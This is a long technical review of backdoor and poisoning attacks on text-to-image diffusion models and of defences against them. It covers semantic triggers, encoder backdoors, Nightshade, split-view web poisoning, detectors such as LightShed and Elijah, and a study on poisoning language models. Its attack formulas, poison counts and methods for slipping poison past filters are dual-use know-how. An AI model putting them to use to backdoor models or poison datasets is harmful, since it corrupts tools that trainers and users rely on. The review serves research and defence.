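A backdoor can also replace a broader category of object than the attacker's captions name. Zhai and colleagues saw their dog-to-cat backdoor turn a "puppy" into a kitten, and concluded that it depends on meaning and doesn't just swap one word for another. This is an example, not a measured rate, but it resembles the bleed-through that Shan and colleagues found, in which a change to "dog" spreads to "puppy". In BadT2I, the spread occurs only when the prompt contains the hidden character, so ordinary users won't encounter it.

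### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can be a meaning rather than a particular string of characters. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor called SemBD that responds to an event described in any wording. In one example, the model draws an astronaut riding a horse on Mars when the prompt describes a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, even if it says "kitty" or "feline" for "cat", or "garden" for "yard".

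The attacker needs access to the model's weights. SemBD edits two sets of matrices in the cross-attention layers. The key matrices help determine where in the picture each word has influence, and the value matrices determine what the word contributes there. For either kind of matrix $W$, the loss has the form

$$\sum_i\big\lVert W^{bd}c_{tr}^{(i)}-W^{clean}c_{ta}\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j\big\lVert W^{bd}c_{reg}^{(j)}-W^{clean}c_{reg}^{(j)}\big\rVert_2^2$$

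$W^{bd}$ is the edited matrix and $W^{clean}$ is the original. The vectors $c_{tr}^{(i)}$ represent 11 descriptions of the trigger event, and $c_{ta}$ represents the attacker's target text. The first sum makes the rest of the denoiser process all 11 descriptions as if they were the target text. The vectors $c_{reg}^{(j)}$ represent fragments of the descriptions, such as "the cat in the yard", and the second sum keeps the model's response to them unchanged.

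New paraphrases also work because similar prompts have similar vectors. If the text vectors of two prompts $y$ and $y'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\lVert W\,\mathcal{T}(y)-W\,\mathcal{T}(y')\rVert_F\le \varepsilon\,\lVert W\rVert_F$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the text encoder and the double bars measure the size of a matrix. The inequality holds for any model, attacked or not, and helps explain why changing the response to one prompt also changes the response to its neighbours. It sets only an upper limit, so it can't tell an attacker exactly where the effect will stop.

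Chen and colleagues tested the backdoor with 100 new descriptions written by GPT-5. It succeeded every time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and averaged 99.8% success on SDXL across six runs. They also measured how often incomplete descriptions triggered it by accident. Without the second sum, the rate was 78% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. With $\lambda$ set to 0.5, it fell to 3.0% and 5.7%.

A separate test with different kinds of altered prompts gave a less favourable picture:

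| Change to the event | Example | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cat | A butterfly flies off in the yard | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| No chase | The cat is in the yard with a butterfly | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No butterfly | The cat moves across the yard | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| No yard | A cat chases a butterfly | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Similar event | A dog chases a butterfly in the yard | 6.2% | 8.0% |
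| Unrelated | People watch a kite at the beach | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The overall rates are probably low because they use text fragments like those in the regularisation term, while the altered prompts are complete sentences that a user might type. On SDXL, a person who asked for a cat chasing a butterfly without mentioning a yard would activate the backdoor three times in ten.

SemBD is still a trigger backdoor, because the attacker chose a combination of ordinary ideas that few people will request. "Cat" and "butterfly" keep their usual meanings in other prompts. But the attack's stealth depends entirely on how rarely that combination appears in real prompts. If the attacker used the same technique with "a woman drinking coffee in a café" as the trigger, far more people would set it off by accident.

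### Encoder backdoors that affect clean prompts

Chen and Zhu examined whether a backdoor can also damage the output for prompts that contain no part of the trigger. They used the method of Struppek and colleagues to retrain Stable Diffusion's text encoder so that a secret character made pictures black and white. When they asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat without the secret character, the model produced a colour picture, so the backdoor had also damaged its response to an ordinary request for that style.

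To test this more widely, they combined 20 subjects with six descriptions of the style, such as "grayscale photo", which gave 120 prompts. Another 120 prompts used the same subjects with neutral descriptions such as "studio photo". For each prompt $x$, they calculated how far the backdoor had turned its text vector away from the original:

$$SDS(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{clean}(x),\,f_{bd}(x)\big)$$

Here $f_{clean}$ and $f_{bd}$ are the encoders before and after the attack. The evaluation also compared the CLIP scores of pictures generated with each encoder from the same starting noise.

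| Attacker's target | Shift in related prompts, relative to neutral ones | Difference in CLIP score change |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times as large | Significant ($t=-3.61$, $p<0.001$) |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times as large | n/a |
| Dog | 1.50 times as large | Not significant ($t=0.21$, $p=0.83$) |

For black-and-white prompts, CLIP scores fell by up to about 0.10, roughly a third of the usual value. Chen and Zhu argue that earlier tests missed this because they averaged over general captions, few of which ask for the affected style. This explanation is convincing, and it applies equally to the FID that Zhai and colleagues reported for their dog-to-cat backdoor.

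Chen and Zhu explain the damage as a distortion of the space of text vectors. Training moves the vectors of many triggered prompts towards the target's vector, but it is also meant to keep those of ordinary prompts where they were. These goals conflict close to the target. Measurements of the local changes support this explanation, since small differences in wording had a larger effect on the shift near the target, and the shifts were concentrated along fewer directions.

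The evidence for objects is weaker. When the target was "dog", prompts about puppies and dog breeds showed no significant average loss. Chen and Zhu point to the worst-affected 5% of prompts, where CLIP scores fell by at least 0.0261 for dog prompts and 0.0229 for neutral ones. But in the worst-affected 1%, scores fell slightly more for neutral prompts, by at least 0.0423 compared with 0.0415 for dog prompts. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that the backdoor harms particular dog prompts.

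The result also depends on the method of attack. When Chen and Zhu planted a black-and-white backdoor through textual inversion, which leaves the encoder unchanged, prompts about the style did about as well as neutral ones.

Chen and Zhu's version of Nightshade trained the model to draw cats for "dog", and it also made the images for "cat" prompts worse. This suggests that a concept attack can damage the destination concept as well as the attacked one. However, they used 100 openly mislabelled pet photographs, without the disguise used in the original attack. They also found changes in the text vectors, which can happen only if training alters the text encoder. Trainers usually leave the encoder frozen, so the result may not apply to the models that Shan and colleagues poisoned.

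Users can therefore notice an encoder backdoor's side effects even if its trigger stays secret. A photographer who often asks for black-and-white pictures might notice that something is wrong without discovering the character that activates the backdoor.

### How Nightshade describes earlier attacks

BadT2I inserts triggers into text prompts. TrojDiff and BadDiffusion attacked models without prompts and put the trigger in the starting noise. Shan and colleagues contrast their work with all three attacks, but mistakenly say that all three insert triggers into text prompts.

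Their account of the attacker's access is more accurate. They say that TrojDiff and BadDiffusion require changes to the diffusion steps and that BadT2I requires a change to the loss, although BadDiffusion also changes the loss.

Shan and colleagues also write that a recent backdoor attack on diffusion models "needs to poison half of the dataset", citing BadT2I by Zhai and colleagues. In the conference version of that paper, half of the dog-to-cat dataset had altered captions, but Zhai and colleagues never claimed that the attack needs this proportion. In a test with the patch backdoor, the patch became more accurate as they increased either the amount of poison or the weight of the backdoor loss.

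The comparison also uses the wrong denominator. Shan and colleagues give the one-half figure when discussing how many millions of pictures an attacker would have to add to a web-scale dataset, but BadT2I's half was 250 pictures in a set the attacker had put together. BadDiffusion doesn't show that attackers generally need to poison half the data either, since 10% already worked well in the hat experiment by Chou and colleagues.

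### Access and effect are separate choices

Nightshade differs from these earlier backdoors in both what the attacker can control and what the attack does. Other attacks described so far cover the remaining combinations of control and effect.

| | A chosen signal activates the effect | An ordinary word activates the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls training or weights | BadT2I and SemBD | BAGM, which adds a Starbucks logo to "coffee" |
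| Attacker only adds training data | Captions whose phrases together reproduce a copyrighted picture | Mislabelled pictures and Nightshade |

The access an attack requires determines who could carry it out and how precisely they can shape it. The word or signal that activates the attack determines who sees the result and how soon anyone is likely to complain. Someone who controls training could easily corrupt "dog" for every user, and someone who controls only captions can plant a trigger phrase that hardly anyone will type.

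To compare the two effects fairly, researchers would have to give the attacker the same access in both cases. They could add the same 750 cat pictures to two copies of a training set, with ordinary dog captions in one copy and the same captions preceded by a hidden character in the other. The hidden-character version might need less poison, because almost no clean training example would counteract it.

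## Can poisoned data or a poisoned model be detected and repaired?

Defences have worked best when the defender already knows the attack method. A trainer can filter pictures and captions before training, a user can examine a finished model for signs of a backdoor, and a service can alter prompts before they reach the generator. Methods for finding triggers do little against concept attacks, but a few ordinary prompts will reveal a successful concept attack.

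### Filtering the training data

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade, on the model they trained from scratch and on updates of SDXL. They made 300 poison samples per attacked concept. They assumed the trainer knew how Nightshade works and had the generator used to make the poison.

Three of the defences score each image-caption pair and discard the most suspicious ones. An alignment filter measures how well the caption describes the picture. High-loss filtering uses a clean pretrained model to find pairs with an unusually large training loss. Gradient-based detection looks for pairs that would change the model's weights in an unusual way. In the table, precision is the share of discarded pairs that were poison. Every detector discarded 10% of the clean pairs.

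| Detector | Poison | Precision | Share of poison found | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Mislabelled pictures | 91% | 89% | n/a |
| Alignment | Nightshade | 63% | 47% | Under 4% |
| High loss | Nightshade | 73% | 47% | Under 5% |
| Gradients | Nightshade | n/a | Under 32% | n/a |

Alignment models learn to match pictures with text and rely on broad features, such as the shape of a dog. A generator's image encoder learns to rebuild pictures and has to record fine detail. Shan and colleagues suggest that this difference is why a perturbation designed for the encoder hardly affects an alignment model. High-loss filtering failed because web data is so varied that many unpoisoned pairs also have a high loss.

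Finding 47% of the poison still left 159 of the 300 samples in the dataset, enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker who wants 100 samples to survive such a filter has to add only about 190. An attacker using plain mislabelled pictures would need about 4,500 to get 500 past the alignment filter, so the filter is a serious obstacle to this simple attack.

Precision would be much lower in a real dataset, where poison is rare. If 300 Nightshade samples are hidden among a million clean pairs, the alignment filter discards 141 of them along with 100,000 clean pairs, a precision of about 0.14%. The trainer couldn't check that many pairs by hand and would have to discard them all. Shan and colleagues warn that removing clean pairs with a high loss would probably harm the model, because unusual examples help it with unusual prompts.

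Defenders can use frequency analysis to look for a sudden rise in the number of captions about one concept. Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 image-text pairs from LAION-5B and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poison samples to the training set of the model trained from scratch changed the frequency by less than 30% for more than 91% of the attacked concepts, so most of the attacks would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

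The method should be more useful for a small update. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 random pairs would include about 160 related to the average attacked concept, so adding 300 poison samples would nearly triple that number. But a news event or a popular film could cause a similar jump, so the trainer would still have to examine the pictures.

### Replacing the captions

A trainer can also replace all the original captions with ones written by a captioning model. This should repair poison that is simply mislabelled, since the model will describe a picture of a cat as a cat. But when Shan and colleagues recaptioned their whole dataset with one such model, BLIP, the Nightshade attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. BLIP usually described an altered photograph of a dog as a dog or something related, so the new caption corrupted the denoiser's training as much as the old one had.

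Attackers can also target captioning models directly. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025) showed that small changes to a picture can make such a model describe it wrongly. An attacker could post an ordinary-looking photograph of a cat, altered so that the captioning model labels it a dog. The trainer's own software then produces the dirty-label poison, so the attacker doesn't have to supply a false caption. The paper found that countermeasures can help, but an attacker who knows about them can adapt the pictures to get past them.

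Recaptioning therefore removes false captions written by people, but it also gives attackers another model to target.

### A detector trained on Nightshade's own output

The Nightshade tests used general-purpose detectors. Shan and colleagues noted that an alignment model customised to the poison might do better, but left this to later work. Nightshade and similar tools are public, so in *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) ran them on pictures to produce as many examples of poison as they needed, then trained a detector on the results.

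Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how the detector works. An autoencoder normally rebuilds its input, but LightShed trains one to suppress the picture's content and output only the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. The program then calculates the Shannon entropy of this output,

$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

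where $p_i$ is the share of the output that has the value $i$. A blank output has an entropy of zero. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as poisoned and subtracts the perturbation to produce a cleaned version, $x_{clean}=x-\hat\delta$.

LightShed detected 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures and passed all the clean ones. If it did as well in practice, an attacker would have to add 500,000 pictures to get about 100 past it. Foerster and colleagues also report that a single detector recognised pictures from several protection tools, including Glaze. These results apply to tools whose output the researchers could study. An attacker with a private method would not provide such examples, but a tool meant for millions of artists can't be kept private. According to the LightShed project page, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total.

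Martin and colleagues found that the perturbations are easy to recognise because, unlike random noise, they have a regular structure that follows the content of the picture. Applying one protection tool after another made this structure easier to detect. They suggest that future tools could use less regular perturbations that vary across the picture.

Removal threatens the purpose of Nightshade more than detection does, because a company that can clean the pictures can train on them after all.

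Other cleaning methods don't need examples of the poison. *IMPRESS* (Cao and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that an image autoencoder tends to rebuild a protected picture less faithfully than a natural one. Martin and colleagues describe a search for a picture that stays close to the protected one but that the autoencoder can rebuild accurately. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\lVert x_{pur}-x_{ptb}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x_{pur}-D(E(x_{pur}))\rVert_2^2$$

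Here $x_{ptb}$ is the protected picture, $x_{pur}$ is the cleaned one, and $E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder. The method partly removed perturbations like those of Glaze, though later work disputes how well it would work in practice. In principle, it should also apply to Nightshade, since the decoder is unlikely to return a dog photograph unchanged if the photograph's latent resembles a cat's.

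An ordinary image-editing model may be enough to remove the protection from pictures. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to generators such as FLUX and GPT-4o with simple instructions like "Denoise the image". This defeated all six protection schemes they tested, and it worked better than LightShed on pictures protected with Mist. More capable generators removed the protection better. The generators also removed perturbations that the researchers had designed specifically to survive the cleaning.

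Nightshade was not among the six schemes, so the result doesn't show that this method removes its poison. Computing time would also be a problem for a large dataset. At one second per picture, one GPU would take about 19 years to clean 600 million pictures. A trainer could instead clean only the pictures that a faster detector flags.

The laboratory behind Nightshade has updated its tools in response to attacks before. The home page of its Glaze project, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, lists changes in Glaze 2.1 to resist "a new attack", but contains no reply to LightShed.

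### Recovering a trigger from the noise

A user who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. Looking at random outputs doesn't help either, as Rawat and colleagues found with GANs. But backdoors like BadDiffusion leave a trace in the denoiser that a defender can search for.

The trace results from how the standard sampler removes noise. Truong and colleagues explain that at each step, the sampler multiplies the denoiser's prediction by $(1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, subtracts the result from the current image, rescales the image, and adds a little fresh noise.

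BadDiffusion's forward process adds $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r$ at each step, where $r$ contains the trigger. For the sampler to subtract the same amount, the denoiser's prediction has to include some multiple $k_t$ of $r$:

$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,k_t=1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad k_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

At the noisiest step, $T$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is almost zero and $\alpha_t$ is close to one, so $k_t$ is about one half. If the denoiser receives noise centred on $r$, its output is centred on about $r/2$. The defender doesn't know $r$, but can use gradient descent to look for a value that minimises

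$$\Big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+r,\,T)\big]-\tfrac{1}{2}r\,\Big\rVert_2^2$$

The search has to avoid $r=0$, which gives a low value for almost any model. The defender then generates pictures with the recovered trigger and checks whether they are all the same or otherwise unusual. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of shift to find and remove backdoors in diffusion models.

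The one-half applies only to BadDiffusion's training loss. TrojDiff trains the denoiser to predict $\epsilon$ alone, so its output stays centred on zero when the input contains the trigger. A search therefore has to allow for different attacks. *TERD*'s general formula covers both of these by giving the picture, the noise and the trigger separate coefficients.

Once the defender knows the trigger, checking a noise vector $x$ is easy. The program calculates

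$$s=\frac{x\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert_2}$$

For ordinary noise, $s$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Adding the trigger raises the mean to $\lVert r\rVert_2$, which is about 12 in the earlier example of a 14-by-14-pixel box, so the two distributions of $s$ hardly overlap. In their benchmark BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues use *TERD* to check noise inputs in this way and *Elijah* to repair the model.

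These searches average over many noise vectors around the trigger, so they work only if the backdoor responds to that whole region. Qi and Xu backdoored flow models using a single random noise image as the trigger, and trained the models to turn the surrounding noise into normal pictures. A similar backdoor in a diffusion model would leave little or no average shift to find.

### Attention and activations

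A trigger in the prompt leaves the noise unchanged, but it can affect the cross-attention maps. For a prompt about a boat on a lake, the map for "boat" normally highlights the boat and the map for "lake" highlights the water. If a trigger makes the model draw the same cat regardless of the rest of the prompt, these words no longer correspond to separate parts of the picture, and their maps become more alike. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the assimilation phenomenon and uses it to detect prompts that contain a trigger.

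Lin and colleagues saw the phenomenon clearly in a model with *VillanDiffusion*'s text backdoor, which produces a fixed picture, but they did not see it with *EvilEdit*, which replaces a dog with a cat. They suggest that replacing a single object hardly affects the other words, so those words' maps stay distinct.

Another of their measurements supports this explanation. They had GPT-4o check how much of the prompt, apart from the attacker's target, still appeared in the triggered picture. The figure was 85% for *EvilEdit*, but only 5.5% for an attack by Struppek and colleagues that replaces the whole prompt. Keeping the rest of the scene intact therefore makes the backdoor harder to notice in both the picture and the attention maps. A more detailed check might still find a mismatch, for example when the attention map for "dog" highlights a region that contains a cat.

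Textual inversion backdoors, which attach the attacker's subject to a new word or phrase, also seem to escape detection by *T2IShield*. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found no assimilation in a model with such a backdoor. They concluded that *T2IShield* was unlikely to detect it, but did not test this.

A trigger can also change how strongly individual neurons respond. Lin and colleagues recorded these responses for clean and triggered inputs at every denoising step. In a small model with BadDiffusion's backdoor, some neurons responded much more strongly to the triggered noise at the start of generation, but the difference then faded. In a version of Stable Diffusion with a DreamBooth backdoor, the neurons differed little from one another at first and more clearly in later steps.

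A defender could record the normal range of responses to ordinary prompts and flag any prompt whose response falls outside it. The measurements suggest that this detector should cover the whole generation process, since the signs appear at different times in different models. They don't show how accurate it would be, because Lin and colleagues knew the triggers and could directly compare prompts with and without them. A defender would also have to distinguish a trigger from a prompt that is merely unusual.

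### Changing the prompt before the model receives it

Chew and colleagues tried a simpler defence that doesn't require finding the trigger. Their program first replaces non-Latin characters in the prompt with the Latin letters they resemble. It then swaps some words for synonyms or translates them, so "white cat" might become "white gato". Finally, it adds small spelling errors, such as "beautful" for "beautiful".

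They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with three kinds of backdoor:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained text encoder | Either of two non-Latin letters | 100% | 0% |
| *VillanDiffusion* | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% |
| *VillanDiffusion* | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% |
| Textual inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% |
| Textual inversion | A made-up word | 100% | 0% |

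The look-alike letters are the easiest trigger to remove, because the program restores the normal spelling. Other triggers can be replaced with synonyms. For example, "beautiful car" and "beautiful automobile" have similar text vectors before the attack. Textual inversion moves the vector for the trigger, "beautiful car", towards that of the attacker's dog breed but leaves "beautiful automobile" where it was, so replacing the first phrase with the second restores the intended meaning.

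*VillanDiffusion* leaves the text encoder unchanged and retrains the denoiser, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. In the examples Chew and colleagues examined, changing the prompt stopped the trigger from dominating the cross-attention maps. The backdoor still worked in more than a quarter of cases, perhaps because some altered prompts produced vectors close enough to those of the original trigger.

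The defence improved FID on ordinary prompts in every test. But FID measures whether the images look realistic, not whether they match the prompt. If a synonym changes the breed of a dog, the picture can still look natural. A CLIP score against the user's original prompt would be a better test of this damage.

The method's design also leaves gaps. A zero-width space doesn't resemble any letter, so the program needs a separate rule to delete it. Triggers defined by meaning are harder to counter. SemBD, the backdoor activated by a description of a cat chasing a butterfly, worked with every new description its developers tried on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A defence that changes the words but preserves the meaning should leave such a trigger intact.

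### Checking for a concept attack

When a textual inversion backdoor has changed only one phrase, a defender can safely replace that phrase with a synonym. This fails against attacks on a whole concept, because the damage spreads to its synonyms too.

Searching for a trigger doesn't help either, because the word that activates the attack is an ordinary one. The noise is ordinary too, and the output is a picture of a cat like those a clean model produces when asked for one, so the only thing wrong is that the picture doesn't match the prompt.

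It is easy to check whether a model's images match their prompts. Nightshade's training images carry a perturbation that gets them past an alignment filter, but the images the poisoned model generates don't have to contain it. Shan and colleagues used CLIP to recognise successful attacks, and a defender can do the same.

A defender can test a word by generating ten images from prompts that use it and raising an alarm if at least five are wrong. Suppose a poisoned model draws the wrong thing for 80% of prompts about dogs, while a clean model does so for 8%. If the errors are independent, the test has a 99.4% chance of raising an alarm for the poisoned model and a 0.06% chance for the clean one. Testing all 22,833 words that Shan and colleagues counted in LAION-Aesthetic would take about 228,000 images and cause about 13 false alarms. Clean models draw rare concepts less reliably, so the defender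 should compare the results with those from an earlier version of the model and not use the same threshold for every word.

The same approach works much less well for triggers. The CLIP text encoder used in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has about 49,000 tokens, so a defender could test each of them on its own. But a four-token trigger, like Zhai and colleagues' "I love diffusion", is one of about $6\times10^{18}$ possible sequences. And if a backdoor changes only dogs, even a one-token trigger could go unnoticed in tests whose prompts don't mention a dog.

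Some attacks on ordinary prompts are hard to notice at first. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026), the attacker distributes a generator that puts an almost invisible logo in every picture. The logo becomes visible only when the user edits the picture with another model, for example by asking it to add a handbag. This happened in 32.2% of edited images on average. The researchers' defence finds the background, where the logos are easiest to hide, and has another model redraw it. This stopped 92.3% of the attacks, and the defender doesn't need to know which logo to look for.

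### Repairing the model

Further training on random clean data is a weak repair, because few of the examples affect the damaged part of the model. Zhai and colleagues' patch backdoor survived 10,000 more training steps, and Nightshade still worked 84% of the time after an update with 200,000 clean pairs.

Choosing the data deliberately should work better than using random pairs, because the defender against a concept attack knows which word is broken and can add correctly captioned pictures of dogs. In the model trained from scratch, Nightshade reached a 90% success rate when the poison equalled 2% of the related clean data. If the same ratio applied to a repair, overcoming 500 poison samples would take more than 25,000 related pictures. The test with 200,000 random pairs included about 330. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from training on clean and poisoned data together.

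Unlearning tries to remove a particular association and leave the rest of the model intact. For a trigger backdoor, the model can serve as its own teacher, because it still behaves correctly without the trigger. If $\hat\epsilon$ is a frozen copy of the backdoored denoiser, $c$ represents an ordinary prompt and $c_\tau$ represents the same prompt with the trigger, the repair can minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\tau)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

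This teaches the model to ignore the trigger, but the defender must find the trigger first, as *Elijah* tries to do for noise triggers. Zhai and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since their backdoor disappeared quickly once the new training captions began with the trigger.

A model damaged by a concept attack can't be repaired using its own outputs, because it no longer produces correct images of a "dog" to train on. Removing the link between "dog" and cats would leave the word without a clear meaning. The defender needs clean pictures or another model to restore the correct meaning.

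The most dependable repair is to return to a clean version of the model, if one exists. If the poison arrived in an update, the trainer can discard the update and train again, but the same poison would return without better filtering of the data. Someone who downloaded a backdoored copy of a public model can replace it with the original, and if only the text encoder is affected, replacing the encoder is enough. If the poison was present when the trainer built the model from scratch, no clean version exists, and starting again could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

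A trainer who wants to keep the rest of an update could train the updated model to match the earlier version on the damaged words. The regularisation term in BadT2I, which preserves the ordinary meaning of "dog" while the attacker plants the backdoor, could serve here with the clean earlier model as $\hat\epsilon$. The training would also have to cover neighbouring concepts, which numbered about 70 for each attacked word in Shan and colleagues' tests on SDXL.

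## Do the laboratory results carry over to models trained on web data?

An attacker can get poison into web-scale training data, but the published experiments don't show how much would be needed to corrupt a generator trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. The largest dataset in Shan and colleagues' training runs held about a million captioned images. Dataset size matters when an attacker's pictures are mixed with everyone else's, but it doesn't hinder someone who publishes a backdoored model, because that person chooses the training data.

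### Buying old web addresses

The makers of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could exploit this by buying domain names that their owners had stopped paying for and putting different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the maker of the list and its later users see different pictures.

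At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar list. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released in August 2022, after nearly a year of collection. An attacker could then have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

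They also replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the data) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model then gave one chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. In another test, the poison made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

Both tests targeted individual pictures. A concept attack is harder by this route because the attacker can't change the captions in a published list. If "dog" is as common in LAION-400M as in LAION-Aesthetic, where it appears in about 0.1% of captions, then about 400,000 captions in the list include the word, and a random 0.01% of the list would contain only about 40 of them. An attacker could choose domains whose pictures have suitable captions, such as a kennel club's old website, but would probably pay more per picture.

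Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month. If someone edits an article just before the copying program reaches it, the edit stays in that copy even if a moderator reverts it minutes later. The program copies articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict when it will reach a given article to within about half an hour. Ignoring obstacles such as bans and editing limits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles this way. This attack is mainly a concern for language models, although some image datasets also link to pictures in Wikipedia articles.

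After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published a SHA-256 hash for each picture. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program that compares the hashes and discards pictures that don't match.

Enforcing the hash check would leave a trainer with only a third of an older dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M. Of its 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons, which changes their hashes. The check also can't detect pictures that were already poisoned when the dataset's makers first collected them, which is how Nightshade is meant to work.

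### Does the number of samples matter, or their share?

Shan and colleagues updated their pretrained models on 100,000 random pairs. About 100 of these would mention "dog", so 100 Nightshade samples roughly equalled the clean ones. An update of 100 million pairs would include about 100,000 captions that mention "dog". The amount of poison it would take depends on what stays constant as the update grows:

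| What stays constant | Poison samples needed | Share of the update |
|---|---|---|
| The number of samples | 100 | 0.0001% |
| 2% of the clean captions about dogs | 2,000 | 0.002% |
| One sample for each clean caption about dogs | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The middle row uses the relation from the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, where a 90% success rate took poison equal to about 2% of the related clean data:

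$$0.02\times 0.001\times 100{,}000{,}000=2{,}000$$

This estimate assumes that the relation also holds for updates, and at a hundred times the scale of the original test. It also assumes that the new captions mention dogs as often as LAION-Aesthetic's do, and that filters don't remove a larger share of the poison than of the clean data. The estimate counts only captions with the word "dog", but the 2% refers to all clean pictures related to the concept. "Dragon" has about twice as many related pictures as captions containing the word, and "sculpture" has about 30 times as many, so the true figure could be well above 2,000.

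The 2% relation can't hold for small updates. Two per cent of 100 captions is two, and two pictures would hardly override what a model has learned from hundreds of thousands of pictures of dogs. An attacker may need a fixed amount of poison to overcome the earlier training, plus an amount that grows with the new clean data. The estimate of 100,000 is probably too high, because the experiments showed that 100 samples were enough in a small update but did not show that fewer would fail.

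Two hundred artists could supply two thousand pictures by contributing ten each, or more to allow for pictures that scrapers miss. They would have to agree on which concept to attack, and preferably on the destination concept too.

### The language-model result

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that poisoning a language model takes almost the same number of samples whatever the model's size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. A hundred such documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much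 clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the effect of the extra clean text. The researchers therefore trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. They also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poison samples the model had seen mattered much more than their share of the training data.

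*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats to generative AI, lists as a key finding the general rule that the success of poisoning depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples and not on the poisoning rate. The experiments it cites for this rule are on language models, and they don't support it for concept attacks on image generators.

The main reason is competition from clean data. A larger set of pictures contains more correctly captioned dogs to counteract an attack on "dog", but hardly any clean document contains the secret trigger, however large the dataset is. The fine-tuning tests in the same study don't show what happens when the clean examples that most directly oppose an attack outnumber the poisoned ones. The researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the added examples were harmless instructions. The examples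 that most directly opposed the backdoor were harmful requests that the model refuses, and there were always as many of these as poisoned examples.

A near-constant number of poison samples is more likely to suffice when the trigger is a hidden character, which clean captions rarely contain. But even for triggers, the evidence from images is mixed. Wang and colleagues' attack, which used ordinary phrases to reassemble a copyrighted picture, grew steadily weaker as they added clean images to the same 118 poison samples. Yao and colleagues poisoned CLIP models, enlarging the dataset while keeping the share of poison fixed. Success rose quickly until there were enough poison samples and then levelled off, so the share was not the only thing that mattered. But because the poison and the clean data grew together, the test can't show that a fixed number of poison samples would keep working as the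 clean data grows.

The language models also learned only simple behaviours. The researchers leave open whether more complex ones need more poison, and whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text.

### How trainers collect data in 2026

Several recent projects still draw on the old lists. *MONET* (2026) presents an open dataset for image generators, with 103.8 million pairs selected from 2.9 billion that came mostly from LAION, COYO and Conceptual 12M. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained on 137 million pairs, with LAION-2B and COYO-700M among its sources. Both lists date from 2022, before Nightshade was available, so a picture that an artist alters today and posts at a new address can't enter through them. An artist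 could put the altered version at the old address, but a trainer who checks hashes would discard it, and the artist may be equally satisfied with that result.

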